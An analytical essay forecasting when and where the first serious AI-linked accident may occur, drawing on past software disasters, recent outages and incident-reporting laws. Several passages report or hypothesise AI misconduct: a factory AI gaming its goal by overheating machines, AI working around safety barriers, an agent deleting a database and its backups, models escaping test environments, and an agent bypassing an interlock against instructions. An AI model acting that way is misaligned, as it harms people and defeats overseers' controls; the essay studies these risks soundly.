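Some industries may adopt AI too slowly for these dangers to appear soon. Arnold and Toner expected a few sensitive sectors, such as aviation, to remain "walled off" for some time. A regulator must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and approval should be hard to get for a method that cannot produce convincing evidence of safety.

This matters most for the top severity tier, because the strictest rules tend to cover machines that can kill many people at once. It also makes an early accident more likely in places with lighter rules, where each machine usually endangers fewer people.

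Regulatory review has let unsafe systems through, however. AECL could sell the Therac-25 by showing that it was about as safe as a machine already on the market, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX without a safety analysis of the final version of MCAS. Certification may also keep out trained AI controllers more effectively than AI-written code, which a manufacturer can submit for review like any other code. The downward adjustment should be largest for AI that directly controls aircraft or similar machinery, and it should shrink if regulators begin to approve such systems.

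### What a proof can prevent

AI can also make software safer through *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which checks particular inputs, a proof can cover every input within its assumptions.

Those assumptions matter even for very simple programs. *Software is infrastructure* describes two nearly identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. One gives the correct 33-digit answer, but the other gives a wrong 18-digit answer because its language stores whole numbers in a limited space. Both programs would pass a proof that ignored this limit.

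Formal verification has long taken too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI could reduce that work by writing the proofs. A computer can check each proof, so engineers would not have to trust the model that wrote it. A proof might show, for example, that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

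Proofs of this kind would have prevented some past failures but not others:

| Failure | Would a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update | Yes, if it ruled out reading beyond the available memory |
| Therac-25 rollover fault | Yes, if it showed that the turntable check always ran |
| Therac-25 editing fault; Ohio alarm fault | Yes, but it would have had to cover several tasks running at once |
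| Ariane 5 | Only if engineers had used the new rocket's trajectory |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Only if engineers had allowed for more than 100 hours of continuous running |
| Panama radiotherapy planning | Only if the specification had covered blocks entered as one shape |
| 737 MAX | No, unless engineers had changed the specification |

A British breast-screening error shows the same limit. In 2018 officials estimated that 135 to 270 women might have had their lives shortened because they were not invited to a final screening. *Software is infrastructure* reports that the cause was a mismatch between the age limit in the national service specification and the definition of age in the computer system. Someone could have proved that the program followed the system's definition without discovering the mistake.

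Proofs may therefore prevent many coding errors without preventing most deaths. Software error in the narrow sense accounted for less than 3% of the deaths in MacKenzie's count. The benefit could grow if AI writes far more code, but someone still has to decide what to prove. A model could mistakenly write the wrong circle into the interceptor program's specification, then correctly prove that the program calculated that circle.

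### Objections to using the record

A forecaster can choose a reference class to suit a conclusion. Someone who starts with CrowdStrike will expect millions of failures and few deaths, while someone who starts with the 737 MAX will expect hundreds of deaths. Setting the rules for inclusion before counting makes this harder, but it doesn't establish which incidents belong in the class. The best available approach is to repeat the forecast with several defensible classes and, if the results differ widely, report the range instead of choosing one.

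A different objection is that the old record looks good only because engineers distrusted computers and surrounded them with other safeguards, as MacKenzie argued. That caution may be fading. Williams describes research on organisations where staff become complacent after a good safety record. They gradually drop procedures to save time, and then something unusual happens and those precautions are needed. Arnold and Toner add that competition can push companies to release AI before they have tested it properly.

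The record already includes some organisations that relaxed too soon, such as AECL when it left out the Therac-20's protective circuits. Others have stayed careful for long periods through constant training and backup systems, as Williams also notes. But a forecast based on the record assumes that companies will remove barriers about as often as they did before. Suppose an interlock stops 99 of every 100 dangerous commands. Without it, the same software would cause 100 times as many accidents, and AI would have to make dangerous commands 100 times rarer to offset this. Evidence that companies are removing independent barriers should therefore change a forecast more than evidence of a modest change in the number of bugs.

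The record is least useful for AI systems that pursue goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats such systems separately from accidents in which complex systems interact unexpectedly. In an example invented by Arnold and Toner, managers tell an AI to minimise unplanned stoppages on a chip factory's packaging line. The AI overheats the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line never starts and never has a stoppage.

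An independent temperature cut-out would have saved those machines, whether the command came from a badly chosen goal or an ordinary bug. But a cut-out protects against an AI only if the AI cannot disable or bypass it. Unlike a bug, an AI may try something else when a barrier blocks it. If each dangerous action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every barrier, and the attempts are independent, a system that tries 100 different actions has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

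Williams reviewed 92 reported AI incidents and found only two in which the AI itself could be seen as malicious. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, bots editing Wikipedia fought over each other's changes. The review dates from 2021, so it offers little reassurance about today's agents. An AI that works around restrictions adapts to defences, much like the attackers the class excludes. Past accidents still show how much damage a machine can do, but they are weak evidence of how often barriers would stop such an AI.

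## Checking the class against AI-linked accidents so far

Whether the first AI-linked disaster has already happened depends on what counts as AI and how many deaths make an accident serious. The AI Incident Database includes the two 737 MAX crashes, although MCAS involved no machine learning. Apart from those crashes, no single accident in the cases below killed ten or more people. If one death is enough, the first disaster had happened by 2018, when a road accident in Arizona killed one person.

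The database covers many kinds of harm, as well as the near misses that McGregor describes. Two recent entries are not engineering accidents. In number 1697, which the database had reached by September 2026, a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. In the other, an AI note-taker added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

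### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A Tesla driver had died in Florida in 2016 while using Autopilot, which assists a driver, but the Tempe case is clearer because Uber's system was doing all the driving. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

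| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects an object and classes it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It changes the class to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classes the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes the class to "unknown" |
| 1.2 | It classes the object as a bicycle again and predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gently |
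| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was more than 100 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the system reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane.

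Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. When the delay began, it was about 22 metres from Herzberg and would have needed about 27 metres to stop under hard braking. Braking at once would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to less than 20.

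Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision. Uber had disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the car's approach. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber had also reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one about five months earlier. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

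The Uber crash is close to the older pattern. Uber had switched off a separate braking system and relied on a person instead, much as AECL had left out hardware protection and relied on its software. As at Boeing, the safety case depended on that person reacting within seconds. The system's trouble in classifying Herzberg was typical of AI, but engineers had chosen the delay, the treatment of her earlier positions and the assumption about where people cross. The accident would not have happened without an AI controller, but much of the fault lay in how that controller was specified.

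### Deaths with driver assistance

Most of the deaths involve driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a driver supervises. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, in which 29 people died. It set aside about half of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. The death toll is therefore 29 or 14, depending on which crashes are included, and it has almost certainly risen since.

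NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. It also examined 109 crashes in more detail. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, which would usually have given an attentive driver time to brake. FirstEnergy's operators and the Uber employee also had time to act but did not.

Counts for driverless cars are harder to interpret, because companies must report crashes regardless of who caused them. NHTSA's first summary of these reports, in June 2022, recorded six deaths with driver assistance and none with automated driving systems. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and killed a person in another vehicle. A count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars would include this one, although the robotaxi did nothing to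 cause it.

None of these figures is a rate. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, but comparing automated systems with human drivers would require knowing how far each had driven on similar roads.

The Tesla crashes provide some evidence about shared faults. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. Those cars all had the same weak checks but did not all crash at once, because each crash also needed a local hazard and an inattentive driver. A shared fault can therefore cause many small accidents over several years. It causes one large accident only if something triggers it in many places at the same time, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

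### The outages of November 2026

Many people suspected AI after a series of outages in the United States in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
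| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other online services | Latent defect in a July update |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and communications links | Flood of messages after a router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified communications network | Security patches, after which some systems did not restart |

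Microsoft published the most detailed explanation, and said that "AI / agents" had not caused its outage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July update to the company's gateway servers passed its load tests and ran for more than three months without trouble. The defect involved locks, which make programs take turns using shared data. A lock would prevent the double withdrawal in the cash-machine example, because the second machine would have to wait. On a server with many processor cores, more tasks can compete for the same lock, and this competition used up the server's processing power and memory. Microsoft had missed the problem because its load tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

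Microsoft (2026) reports that three things then coincided: planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from its Teams service to the same servers, and the North American peak. It says its servers could normally have handled all three together.

As servers stopped responding, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Suppose 100 servers each carry 1% of the traffic. With 14 out of service, roughly the share Microsoft had lost, each of the other 86 carries 1.16%. If 20 of those fail, the remaining 66 each carry 1.52%, about 50% more than at the start. Power moved between Ohio's transmission lines in much the same way in 2003. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive. The usual tools for reversing a bad update did not work quickly on one that was months old. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according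 to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

### The grounding of US flights

The FAA halted departures nationwide for four hours and 45 minutes on 13 November. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* describes about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies still worked, and stopping departures kept more aircraft from entering the disrupted airspace.

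Two explanations have emerged, and neither involves AI. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. When they returned in November, one of them "forced it through" despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Both explanations could be true, but they place the responsibility differently.

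L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Like Ariane 4's successful flights, that record could not rule out failure under a new combination of conditions. Controllers also reported trouble on both their main and backup lines, so the two were not fully independent.

### Patches for flaws that AI had found

The link between AI and the NSA outage is better supported. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said publicly that the outage followed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. The NSA said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance.

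The evidence about the banks is weaker. Rushed patches are a plausible cause of their outages, but nobody has confirmed it. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which three unnamed people said bank executives had privately told Congress that rushed patches were to blame. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the outages to badly implemented patches. But JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug, and *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) quotes the head of a US banking regulator calling the outage an "isolated incident".

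Organizations are under pressure to install more fixes. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling an important system, and the chances were independent, the chance that a month's fixes would disable at least one such system would rise from about 2% to 13%. The FDA's recall data also suggest that changing software is risky, since most of the software defects behind those recalls were introduced during later changes.

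Experts disagree about how long these outages will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies repair old flaws, and compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls the outages a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch may not see which other systems it affects. If Shah is right, the outages will continue until companies improve their testing, even if AI finds fewer flaws.

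Even if confirmed, these outages would not be AI-linked disasters. AI found the flaws, but it did none of the three things in the definition unless it also wrote or installed a faulty patch. No one reported deaths or physical damage at the NSA or the banks, either.

### A chlorine alarm sent by email

The Microsoft outage contributed to injuries. On 13 November an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into a pool at the Hotel Ling Bao in Brühl, Germany. According to Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault*, the pool's safety system emailed a warning, but staff never received it because of the outage. Fifteen guests were hurt, and four went to hospital.

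The Microsoft outage removed the warning, much as the alarm fault did in Ohio, but Microsoft's software did not control the chlorine, and the dosing system had already failed. *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling the injuries a direct result of the outage. A sensor that shut off the pump at a high chlorine level would not have depended on email. Nobody died, so the accident falls outside the class, but it shows how office software can become part of a safety system without its maker's involvement.

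### Outages blamed on AI-written code

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that AI-written code often causes trouble. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also said that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before engineers fully understood it.

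Undo benefits if companies worry about bugs, and the answers rest on the leaders' own judgement of what AI had caused. The headline figure of 81% also counts companies, not faults. If 1 release in 100 caused an incident, a company releasing software every working day would have a 73% chance of at least one in six months. The 81% could therefore be true even if AI-written code is no worse than human code, and it doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

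Specific cases are harder to find. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) warns about unreviewed AI code but concedes that nobody can trace any of the November outages to it. When the Financial Times linked Amazon's retail outages in March to AI-assisted changes, Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of them.

The clearest cases of damage by AI agents involve data. Woodruff describes an agent that, in April 2026, deleted a startup's production database and all its volume backups with a single command in nine seconds. The loss does not count as physical destruction, but the agent acted faster than a person could intervene, and the backups gave no protection because the same command deleted them.

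### Damage to data-centre equipment

Reports emerged in August 2026 that sharp swings in the power demand of AI computing had caused batteries, generators and cooling units to malfunction or wear out early. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor of news about AI incidents, lists them under *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*. The entry's summary is AI-generated, does not represent the OECD's official view, and gives no figure for the losses.

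The monitor classes this as an AI incident because the damage would not have happened without AI. The incident does not count under the narrower definition, because the AI neither controlled the equipment nor wrote its software. The AI workload placed unusual demands on the electricity supply, and another kind of computing with the same power swings would presumably have caused the same wear.

### Which predictions have held

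The older record suggested that most fatal accidents would be small, and the driving deaths fit that pattern. It also suggested that harm would follow where no independent barrier worked, and this held at least in Tempe, where the evidence is detailed enough to check. In the Microsoft outage, a latent fault again passed testing and caused a failure only when the right conditions arose. But that outage involved conventional software, so it supports the older record without showing that AI will follow it.

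The lack of large accidents is weak evidence about other settings, because few cars carry as many as ten people. That limit would not apply to an AI controller in a chemical plant.

No one has yet seen what happens when AI-written code with a dangerous fault runs many powerful machines, or when an agent can both command such a machine and disable its protection.

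## Estimating the scale and form of the first serious AI-linked disaster

AI-linked road accidents have already killed people one or two at a time, so the open question is when AI will contribute to a larger accident. A rough forecast needs three numbers: how often software of any kind contributes to a fatal accident, what share of those accidents would not have happened without AI, and how many of them are large.

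### The chance of at least one accident

The starting point is 12 fatal accidents a year, the scaled-up figure from the news survey and the top of the range in the published counts. Let *s* be the share in which AI is a necessary contributor, and T the number of years. The expected number of AI-linked accidents is 12 × s × T. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least one:

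P = 1 − exp(−12sT)

The second term is the chance of no accident. If s is 1%, the expected number of accidents over two years is 12 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.24. The chance of none is exp(−0.24), or 79%, so the chance of at least one is 21%. If s is 10%, the expected number is 2.4 and the chance of at least one is 91%.

If one fatal accident in ten kills at least 100 people, a slightly higher share than in MacKenzie's count, the rate of such accidents drops to 1.2 a year and the two chances to about 2% and 21%.

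That assumption is hard to reconcile with the news survey. At 1.2 a year, there would have been about 38 such accidents in the survey's 32 years, with at least 3,800 deaths. But *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* found only 1,691 deaths in a sample that should have included nearly all disasters of that size. Most of the 12 accidents a year are small, while the share of one in ten is what one would expect from a count that missed many small accidents, so multiplying the two overstates the number of large ones.

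It is safer to count large accidents directly, because they are hard to miss. MacKenzie found eight with at least 10 deaths in about 15 years, three of which had at least 100. Those rates give much lower chances:

| Size of accident | Rate for all software, per year | Chance in two years if s = 1% | Chance in two years if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 death | 12 | 21% | 91% |
| At least 10 deaths, counted directly | 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
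| At least 100 deaths, assuming one in ten | 1.2 | 2% | 21% |
| At least 100 deaths, counted directly | 0.2 | 0.4% | 4% |

MacKenzie's count ended in 1992, but later accidents don't suggest a much higher rate. With the crashes at Cali and on Guam and the two 737 MAX crashes, the total since 1978 is seven accidents with at least 100 deaths, or about one every seven years, though the list is probably incomplete.

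### The share that involves AI

When the expected number of accidents is small, doubling any input roughly doubles the result, so the most uncertain input adds the most uncertainty to the result. The published counts put the base rate between 2 and 12 a year, a sixfold range, and the range for s is wider.

Suppose a factory replaces 5% of its control software each year and AI writes half of the new code. After two years, AI has written 5% of the code in use. If old and new code are equally dangerous, s is 5%. But changes introduced almost 80% of the software defects behind the FDA's recalls. If the newest tenth of the factory's code caused 80% of its accidents, and AI wrote half of that tenth, s would be 40%.

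Road accidents provide a rough measurement. NHTSA linked driver misuse to at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes in the seven years to August 2023. That is nearly two a year, or about 15% of 12 a year. But a search for the word "glitch" would have missed many of these crashes, so the two figures do not come from the same population. They are also of little use for estimating large accidents.

The absence of large AI accidents so far does not narrow the range much. At a rate of 0.5 a year, about four accidents with at least 10 deaths would be expected since the Tempe crash in 2018. If AI had been necessary to 10% of such accidents throughout that period, there would still have been a 67% chance of seeing no AI-linked accident of that size.

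Investigators could measure s by recording in every accident report whether AI wrote the faulty code, issued the command or changed the setting. They would need a rule for shared authorship. In the comments on Manifold's prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, one trader suggested that ChatGPT might have written the faulty CrowdStrike code. The market's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. Under the definition used here, an accident would count as AI-linked despite human review if it would not have happened without the AI's code.

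The base rate is easier to improve. Researchers could combine regulators' files to capture single deaths that never reach the news, while still counting large accidents separately.

Shared faults also weaken the formula's assumption that accidents are independent. If s is 10% and accidents come in groups of three from the same fault, the 2.4 accidents expected in two years amount to 0.8 groups. The chance of at least one accident falls from 91% to 55%, but if one happens, more are likely to follow.

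### What the accident might look like

The best-supported prediction is that the fault will be present for a long time before it causes a disaster, as with the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. This is partly because engineers usually find and remove faults that appear in the first week. The same pattern should hold for AI-written code, but it may not hold for agents, which can do damage within seconds of starting work.

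The cases moderately support expecting several harmful events before anyone recognises the cause, as happened with the Therac-25 and in Panama. In both cases the machine harmed one person at a time and the injuries had other plausible explanations. The 737 MAX fits less well, because Boeing had named MCAS before the second crash. Ariane 5 and the blackout were single events that nobody could overlook.

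After the first serious AI accident, the manufacturer is more likely to deny that its system was at fault than investigators are to blame the operators first. The physicists in Panama and the Uber operator at Tempe did take much of the blame. But AECL denied that the Therac-25 could have given an overdose, and did not accuse its operators of mistakes.

Most of the deaths in the four cases came from the 737 MAX, whose software met its specification. The evidence is more even by number of cases, since coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, the blackout and the Patriot failure. A trained controller has no complete specification, so the nearest equivalent to software that met its specification would be a model that had passed all its tests.

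Every case lacked a working independent barrier, but there is much less evidence that someone removed one to save money. Uber had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's emergency braking, and FirstEnergy never had an independent check on its alarms. The clearest evidence of cost pressure is that Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of training. A forecaster should therefore look for missing barriers without assuming why they are missing.

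### Where it might happen

The likely death toll of the first serious AI accident depends on how many people one machine can harm. The number of copies of that machine in use affects how often a shared fault causes an accident. The examples below give a rough comparison.

| Setting | Harm from one failure | Number of copies in a past case | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart implants | One patient | More than 200,000 recalled over software problems, 1990–2000 | Single deaths that may look natural |
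| Cars | A few people | About two million Teslas recalled in 2023 | Many small crashes over several years |
| Airliners | Hundreds of people | Fewer than 400 737 MAXs in early 2019 | One or two very large accidents |
| Power grids | Millions without electricity | More than 100 utilities sent the alarm patch | A blackout with a disputed death toll |
| Chemical plants | Possibly thousands of people near the worst sites | No comparable case | A rare release, possibly larger than any past software accident |

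Most past control-software accidents with at least 100 deaths involved airliners, but certification should delay machine-learned controllers in aviation for longer than in most industries. Cars already use such controllers, but a single crash rarely kills ten people. The first AI accident with ten or more deaths therefore seems more likely in an industrial plant or public infrastructure, where software can do more damage than in a car and approval may be less strict than for airliners. This estimate relies on a judgement about where AI will be adopted first, because past death tolls alone would suggest aviation.

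Safety and warning systems are easy to overlook because they may not control anything powerful. In the news survey, deaths were more common in stories about government software, usually during disaster response. A software fault stopped tornado warnings in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2005. Another warning system failed during the 2012 Colorado wildfires, and residents who relied on automated telephone calls did not know to leave. In 2008, a malfunction in the program controlling a Russian nuclear submarine's fire-suppression system killed 20 people. An AI fault in similar equipment could cause an accident in the middle severity tier even if only one copy of the system existed.

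### Published forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median AI expert said 62%. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035.

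Under the Poisson formula, the experts' estimate of a 62% chance over about 24 years implies 0.04 events a year, or one every 25 years. If software of all kinds contributes to 0.2 to 0.5 accidents of roughly this size each year, AI would have to be a necessary cause of 8% to 20% of them to match that rate. But the survey included cyberattacks and military systems, so the implied share for accidents alone is lower. Respondents most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and ranked transport accidents lower.

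Forecasting websites give higher and less consistent figures. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports an 80% chance on Metaculus that, before 2032, an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and a 25% chance for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The financial threshold explains part of the gap between these figures and the worked forecast, because a software failure can cost $1 billion without hurting anyone. In the news survey, 28 stories gave a sum of money, and the sums ranged from $625 to $7 billion, with a median of $7.7 million. The Metaculus questions also exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI, which, read strictly, would rule out a case like Tempe.

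The same comparison showed contradictory forecasts on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money. Traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Both markets had fewer than 15 traders.

In a busier market, traders bet on whether a single AI incident will cause at least $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough. In mid-2025, Manifold traders gave such an incident a 34% chance by the end of 2026 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. These odds are a poor check on a forecast of engineering accidents, because the market excludes traditional software bugs but includes AI-led cyberattacks and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves.

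The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. They expected that outcome, but so would anyone who had forecast 20%. The question was about an attack, so it provides almost no evidence about accidents.

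The boldest prediction is from the consultancy Gartner (2026), which announced in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a model that balances supply and demand on a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner recommends an override for human operators, monitoring that can reverse changes, and a full simulated copy of each system for testing updates.

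This mechanism is plausible and resembles the 737 MAX crashes, in which software reacted to a danger that did not exist. But Gartner gave no probability, and did not say how much infrastructure must shut down or for how long. If software accidents shut down a national service somewhere in the G20 once a year on average, about four-fifths of them would have to be accidents that would not have happened without AI for there to be a 90% chance of at least one such AI-linked shutdown by the end of 2028.

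CybersecAsia rightly complains that the prediction appeared in a press release without a full account of its method. It adds that vendors can easily amplify such claims in their marketing, and argues that weak governance is a greater danger than AI itself, for example when automated accounts have more access than they need. This contrast between AI error and bad governance is less useful, because the 2003 blackout needed both a software fault and poor management. CybersecAsia's main historical example, the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, followed a ransomware attack and so is not evidence about accidents.

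### The likely response

Reforms after past software disasters mostly stayed within the affected industry. The Therac-25 accidents led to closer scrutiny of medical software, the 2003 Northeast blackout to mandatory rules for the grid, and the 737 MAX crashes to a law on aircraft certification. None of these led to a general law on control software.

Reform also tended to come only after repeated accidents, as with the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. Ariane 5 is the clearest exception. The 2003 blackout is only a partial exception, because earlier blackouts had exposed many of the same weaknesses.

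Disasters outside software show how strong the reaction within an industry can be. NASA stopped flying the space shuttle for more than two years after Challenger broke up in 1986. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators did not authorise construction of another nuclear power plant until 2012.

AI may not follow this pattern, because politicians already treat it as a separate industry. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to alarm over rogue AI by reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for mandatory standards covering all AI companies, independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns.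 The incidents it cites involved models that escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. If officials propose rules this broad after such incidents, a fatal accident in a hospital or factory would probably bring action against AI developers as well as the machine's manufacturer.

### Whether anyone would have to report it

Three US states have passed laws that include incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws would probably not cover a modern equivalent of the Therac-25 accidents.

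California's law is SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
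- A "catastrophic risk" materialises. This means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property loss, and involves one of three kinds of conduct. The model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
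- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. The amended text (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

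Suppose a frontier model writes the code for a new radiotherapy machine and includes the race condition from Tyler. Months later, the machine kills a patient. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, one death is far below the threshold of 50, and the model has deceived no one. It is not even running at the time, so it is hard to call the accident a loss of control. Other versions of the accident give different answers:

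| Accident | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| AI-written code with a race condition kills one patient | Almost certainly not |
| AI-written code with a faulty specification crashes an airliner and kills 189 people | Probably not, because the death toll is high enough but the conduct is not on the list |
| A small neural network built for the machine gives an overdose | No, because it is not a frontier model |
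| An agent running on a frontier model sets the wrong dose by mistake | Unclear, because neither law defines "loss of control" |
| The same agent bypasses an interlock against its instructions and injures a patient | Probably, as a loss of control |

The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, which might never hear about the accident. The hospital has no duty under either law, although any member of the public may submit a report. US rules for medical devices had a similar gap until 1990.

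One defence of these laws is that legislators meant them for catastrophes from the most powerful models, and that other regulators already oversee dangerous machines. Under the medical-device rules, a US hospital would now have to report a death involving a radiotherapy machine. That report would help measure s only if it recorded whether AI had written the machine's code.

Forecasters will get limited information even about the incidents that developers report, because the California and New York laws both exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's recommendations would expand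 incident reporting, but they are not yet law.
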